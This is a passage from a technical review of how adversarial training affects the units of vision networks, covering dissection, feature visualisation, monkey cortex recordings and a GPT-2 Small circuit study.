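where x is the clean image, x\* its attacked version, y the correct class and φ the activations in the last convolutional layer. The last term is zero when the attack leaves those activations unchanged. They set α to 0.5 and β to 0.1, and fine-tuned AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 against a ten-step attack.

After adversarial training, the attacked images that most activated a unit looked much like the clean images that most activated it. Even the most specific units now responded to the content of the image rather than the target class. In VGG-16, the distance ratio r₁ fell from 1.26 to 0.99 and r₂ rose from 0.73 to 0.92. Clean images would average 1 on both, so the attacked images were again grouped with their own class, though still shifted slightly towards the target class.

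However, Dong and colleagues took these measurements on the 500,000 images they had made to fool the original networks. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after adversarial training, on those images and under FGSM, the single-step attack.

| Network | Clean | Old attacked images | FGSM, ε = 1/255 | FGSM, ε = 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 54.5 → 49.9 | 0.3 → 41.4 | 9.0 → 21.2 | 0.4 → 3.8 |
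| VGG-16 | 68.2 → 62.8 | 0.3 → 45.7 | 15.1 → 47.7 | 2.0 → 10.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 66.4 → 64.2 | 0.0 → 46.4 | 4.4 → 20.7 | 0.6 → 3.6 |

The new networks resisted the old adversarial images far better than they resisted FGSM at 5/255, a weak attack. So part of the improvement in the units may only mean that the old perturbations no longer worked.

In 2019, Dong and colleagues used FGSM images made for each network, which is a fairer test. They scored each unit by how closely related the classes of its most activating images were. After adversarial training, the ResNet-18's average score on attacked images rose from 0.0133 to 0.0206, while its score on clean images hardly changed (0.0261 before, 0.0251 after). The gap between clean and attacked images shrank by about 65% in the ResNet-18, 39% in VGG-16 and 13% in AlexNet. Clean accuracy fell by 12.3 points in the ResNet-18, 5.6 in VGG-16 and 10.7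 in AlexNet.

Object labels didn't recover as well. Under an iterative attack, adversarial training raised the share of VGG-16 units that matched an object from 6.4% to 17.4%, still well below the 30.9% on clean images. In the ResNet-18, the share only rose from 6.1% to 6.8%, although this network had gained the most in consistency. This may be because the networks were trained on FGSM images, which are made in a single step. Mądry and colleagues had found that training on a single large step can leave a network vulnerable to stronger attacks.

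Neither paper compares the new networks with ones trained on the same attacks without the penalty (β = 0), so it isn't clear how much the penalty contributed. Zhang and colleagues later added a similar penalty to ordinary adversarial training and gained only about 2 points under PGD, which suggests that most of the improvement may come from training on attacked images.

### More texture units, fewer object units

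The training also changed what the units matched on clean images. In the ResNet-18, the share of texture units rose from 12.7% to 21.3%, while the share of object units stayed at 33.8%. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, found a similar shift in networks trained without any penalty on the units. They dissected AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, comparing a standard version of each with one trained against PGD at an L2 budget of 3.

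The robust GoogLeNet had 102% more colour units and 34% more texture units than the standard one, but 20% fewer object units and 26% fewer part units. AlexNet changed in the same direction, with 117% more colour units, 7% more texture units and 28% fewer object units. The increases in colour and texture units were often larger in the higher layers, where object units are normally most common. The remaining object units also tended to detect simpler objects. The robust AlexNet had 30 fewer units for dogs, 13 fewer for cats and 11 fewer for people, but 40 more for sky and 12 more for ceilings.

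This counts against the belief that robust units are more meaningful, at least if "meaningful" refers to the objects people name. But robustness may not be the direct cause. The robust GoogLeNet classified only 43.6% of clean images correctly, compared with 69.8% for the standard one, and a network that is worse at telling dogs from cats may have fewer units for either. Dissecting an ordinary network that stopped training at 43.6% accuracy would help separate the effect of robustness from that of lower accuracy.

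Chen and colleagues also dissected a ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained on images with scrambled textures. It too had more colour and texture units and fewer object and part units than the standard network, although it was not trained on adversarial examples. Fine-tuning it on ordinary photographs reversed much of the change.

Chen and colleagues suggest that simpler units make the networks robust. In AlexNet, each robust unit matched 22.4 concepts on average, compared with 26.1 for a standard one, and they conclude that matching fewer concepts leaves less room for adversarial inputs. This doesn't follow, because they counted concepts in ordinary photographs, and a unit that matches few of those could still respond to many unnatural patterns. They also counted any match with an IoU of at least 1%, a much lower threshold than the 4% used in the original dissection studies.

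Another of their explanations is that the robust networks' first filters are smoother and block pixel-level noise. The robust AlexNet classified 56.0% of images with Gaussian noise correctly, compared with 10.8% for the standard one. But the robust GoogLeNet also had smoother filters and classified only 26.6% correctly, compared with 56.4% for the standard one, so smooth filters may help but don't guarantee resistance to noise.

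### Texture units in networks that rely on shape

The robust networks' preference for texture units is surprising because the networks themselves relied more on shape. Chen and colleagues tested both robust and standard networks on images with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either cue, the robust networks followed the shape 67% of the time, and the standard ones 25%.

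Chen and colleagues removed units one at a time to see how texture units could support this, counting how many shape-based and texture-based answers changed. In the robust AlexNet, removing a unit with the texture label "banded" changed 17 shape-based answers and 19 texture-based ones, many of them for knives and bottles. In the standard AlexNet, removing texture units changed almost twice as many texture-based answers as shape-based ones on average, while in the robust version the numbers were about equal. The researchers conclude that robust units are generalists, and that a single dissection label leaves out much of what a unit does.

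The comparison doesn't adjust for how many answers of each type there were to change. The standard AlexNet gave about 2.8 texture-based answers for every shape-based one, so 800 answers would include about 590 texture-based and 210 shape-based ones. A unit that affected 2% of each type would change about 12 texture-based answers and 4 shape-based ones. A ratio of nearly two to one therefore means that the texture units affected a smaller share of the texture-based answers than of the shape-based ones. In the robust AlexNet, shape-based answers were almost twice as common, so equal numbers mean that the texture units affected a larger share of the texture-based answers. The results still show that units with texture labels contribute to recognising shapes, but not that robust training made those units less specialised in texture.

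### Why the units of robust networks give clearer pictures

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used feature visualisation and reached a much more favourable view of robust units. They started from noise or a random photograph and used none of the extra constraints that the method usually needs to produce anything recognisable.

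In an ordinary ResNet-50, altering an image to activate a given unit more strongly often produced something that resembled the starting image or showed abstract patterns. In an adversarially trained one, it produced the same recognisable feature, such as stripes or red limbs, whatever the starting image. That feature also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most. The evidence is mainly example pictures, with no count of how many units produced recognisable features.

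Both groups looked at the same part of the network. Engstrom and colleagues studied the layer just before the output, which in a ResNet-50 contains the averages of the 2,048 maps in the last convolutional stage. Chen and colleagues dissected that stage.

Dissection depends on what a unit responds to in photographs, while visualisation shows which changes to the pixels raise its activation most easily. In an ordinary network, patterns too faint for people to recognise can raise the activation a lot, so the picture needs no visible object. Adversarial training makes the network less responsive to such patterns, so raising the activation takes changes that people can see. This applies to simple units as well as complex ones. A stripe unit in a robust network can give a clear picture of stripes, and dissection would still count it as a texture unit. The pictures are therefore good evidence that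 robust units respond less to faint patterns, but not that they detect more complex things.

Engstrom and colleagues also tried to make one image's activations match another's, much as Sabour and colleagues had done. In the ordinary network, they could come close to the target's activations while barely changing the source image. In the robust network, they had to change the image far beyond the limit used in training, and when they set no limit, the resulting image looked like the target. They describe robustness as a prior, meaning that training builds in the assumption that changes people don't notice shouldn't matter.

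*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports the same visualisation advantage for a newer kind of model, the image encoders of adversarially trained CLIP models. When the researchers reconstructed an image from its activations, different random starting points gave different pictures, some mirrored, but all with the original content. Geirhos and colleagues' test would be worth repeating on such models to see whether visualisations and photographs now take similar paths through the network.

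### Units that stay at zero

Suri and Evans also noticed that, in VGG-19 networks trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training set more of the last-layer features to zero than ordinary training did. This could protect a network, because a ReLU unit whose input is −2 stays at zero until a perturbation raises its input by more than 2, while a unit whose input is +2 passes on even the smallest change.

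But a network can gain some robustness with nearly all its units active. Suri and Evans's own training method left them active and still made attacks less successful. Their figure also pools the activations, so we can't tell from it whether adversarial training made some units permanently inactive or made every unit active on fewer images.

### Single sites in monkey visual cortex

People rarely notice the perturbations that fool ordinary networks, so one might expect the neurons behind human and monkey vision to be especially stable. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, tested this in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the monkey visual system that is important for recognising objects. They measured the sensitivity of a site or unit i as

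sensitivity = average over images of [ max |rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(x + δ)| ] / σᵢ

where rᵢ is its response, δ any perturbation within an L2 budget, and σᵢ the standard deviation of its responses to clean images. Dividing by σᵢ makes it possible to compare a neural response in spikes per second with a network activation.

Nobody can calculate gradients through a monkey's brain, so they used a substitute:

1. They connected a robust ResNet-50 to 21 outputs, one for each recording site.
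2. For each site, they ran PGD on this model to find perturbations that should change the site's response most.
3. They showed the clean and perturbed images to a monkey with electrodes implanted in its cortex.
4. They trained the model on the recorded responses and repeated the process over six days.

At a perturbation budget of 1, the measured changes grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth. In a separate test, people detected perturbations of this size 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

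Adversarial attacks changed the responses of units in a standard ResNet-50 by more than ten times their normal standard deviation, and the monkey's sites were about ten times less sensitive. Units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the monkey's sites. Guo and colleagues could attack the networks directly but the monkey only through an imperfect model, so the difference between the adversarially trained units and the monkey's sites is probably larger than measured. For the same reason, the difference between the standard units and the monkey's sites may be less than tenfold.

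The attacks could also make a site respond strongly to images outside its preferred category. For each site, Guo and colleagues perturbed images from a category that normally produced a weak response, such as dogs. With an average L2 budget of 4.0, these images produced as strong a response as the site's preferred category. With a budget of 10, the response reached 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the preferred category, although the perturbed images usually didn't look like that category. A label for a biological site can therefore fail under attack, as the label for Dong and colleagues' bird-head unit did.

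Guo and colleagues offer two explanations for how monkeys might see reliably with such sensitive neurons. The monkeys' vision may be less robust than people assume, or the brain may correct the errors by combining many neurons. The second explanation is plausible because if a later area averages 100 equally variable sites, moving one site by a standard deviation moves the average by only a hundredth of that. Guo and colleagues attacked each site separately and didn't test whether the monkey misidentified anything, so they can't tell whether a small perturbation could push many sites in the same harmful direction. They recorded all 21 sites at once, so their data could at least be used to measure how far an attack on one site moves the others. An electrode can also pick up several neurons, so a site may be more or less sensitive than the neurons recorded there.

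Robust units don't guarantee a robust classifier either. Chen and colleagues' ResNet-50 was adversarially trained with the same budget as the networks in the monkey comparison. It classified 57.9% of images correctly when they were clean and 36.1% under attack, a loss of more than a third of its correct answers, even though units in a network trained this way are at least as stable as the monkey's sites.

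Adding noise may be another way to get reliable answers from unreliable units. Biological neurons respond slightly differently each time they receive the same input. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) reports that adding similar randomness to artificial networks makes them more robust, for both images and sounds. Unlike adversarial training, this method works by making the activations for clean and attacked inputs overlap, so a small change is harder to distinguish from ordinary variation. But too much noise also blurs the differences between clean inputs. A fair test has to average the gradients over many noisy runs, because a single run can give the attack a misleading gradient.

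### Recent tests and the question of cause

Chen and colleagues' networks date from 2020, and the newer studies don't repeat their dissection. There is some evidence, though, that more recent robust classifiers still show the pattern Bau and colleagues saw in their ski resort example. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) examined five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. When PGD succeeded, the units important for the true class became less active on average, and those important for the wrong class became more active. When PGD failed, activations fell in all groups of units. The attack's goal again accounts for part of the pattern in successful attacks.

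*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) provides a more controlled test on the language model GPT-2 Small. Elimadi continued training two copies of the same trained model, one normally and one against PGD, using the same text in the same order. The attacks changed the lists of numbers that represent the words, not the words themselves. They raised the loss by 1.64 in the normally trained copy and 0.36 in the copy trained against PGD.

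Both copies scored above 99% on a task that involves completing sentences such as "When Anna and Ben went to the shop, Ben gave a drink to" with the right name. Elimadi then trained SAEs on both and counted the features active at the relevant words. The normal copy had 1,612 and the robust one had 1,196, or 26% fewer. It took 343 features to account for 90% of the features' estimated effect on the answer in the normal copy, and 276 in the robust one. These are 21% and 23% of the active features, so the effect wasn't more concentrated in the robust copy.

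Fewer features didn't always mean a simpler mechanism. Elimadi also looked for the smallest set of connections between attention heads and other components that would preserve a given share of the model's performance on the task, with all other connections carrying values from an altered sentence:

| Share of performance preserved | Connections, normal copy | Connections, robust copy |
|---|---|---|
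| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The search tried only certain sizes, so these figures are upper limits. At 90%, for example, the normal copy needs somewhere between 2,000 and 4,000 connections, and the robust copy needs between 512 and 1,000. The robust copy's advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared with weaker adversarial training and with a different collection of text. The evidence still comes from one small, old model and one task, and Elimadi didn't attack the model on that task.

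Because the two copies differed only in their training, Elimadi's experiment is good evidence that adversarial training makes a model's features simpler. It doesn't establish that simpler features make the model robust. To test that, researchers would have to simplify a network's units without using attacks, then attack the simplified network. They could start with the ResNet-50 trained on scrambled textures, since its units changed in much the same way as those of the robust ResNet-50. If PGD fooled it as easily as it fools a standard network, that would show that the shift from objects to colours and textures is not enough to make a network robust.
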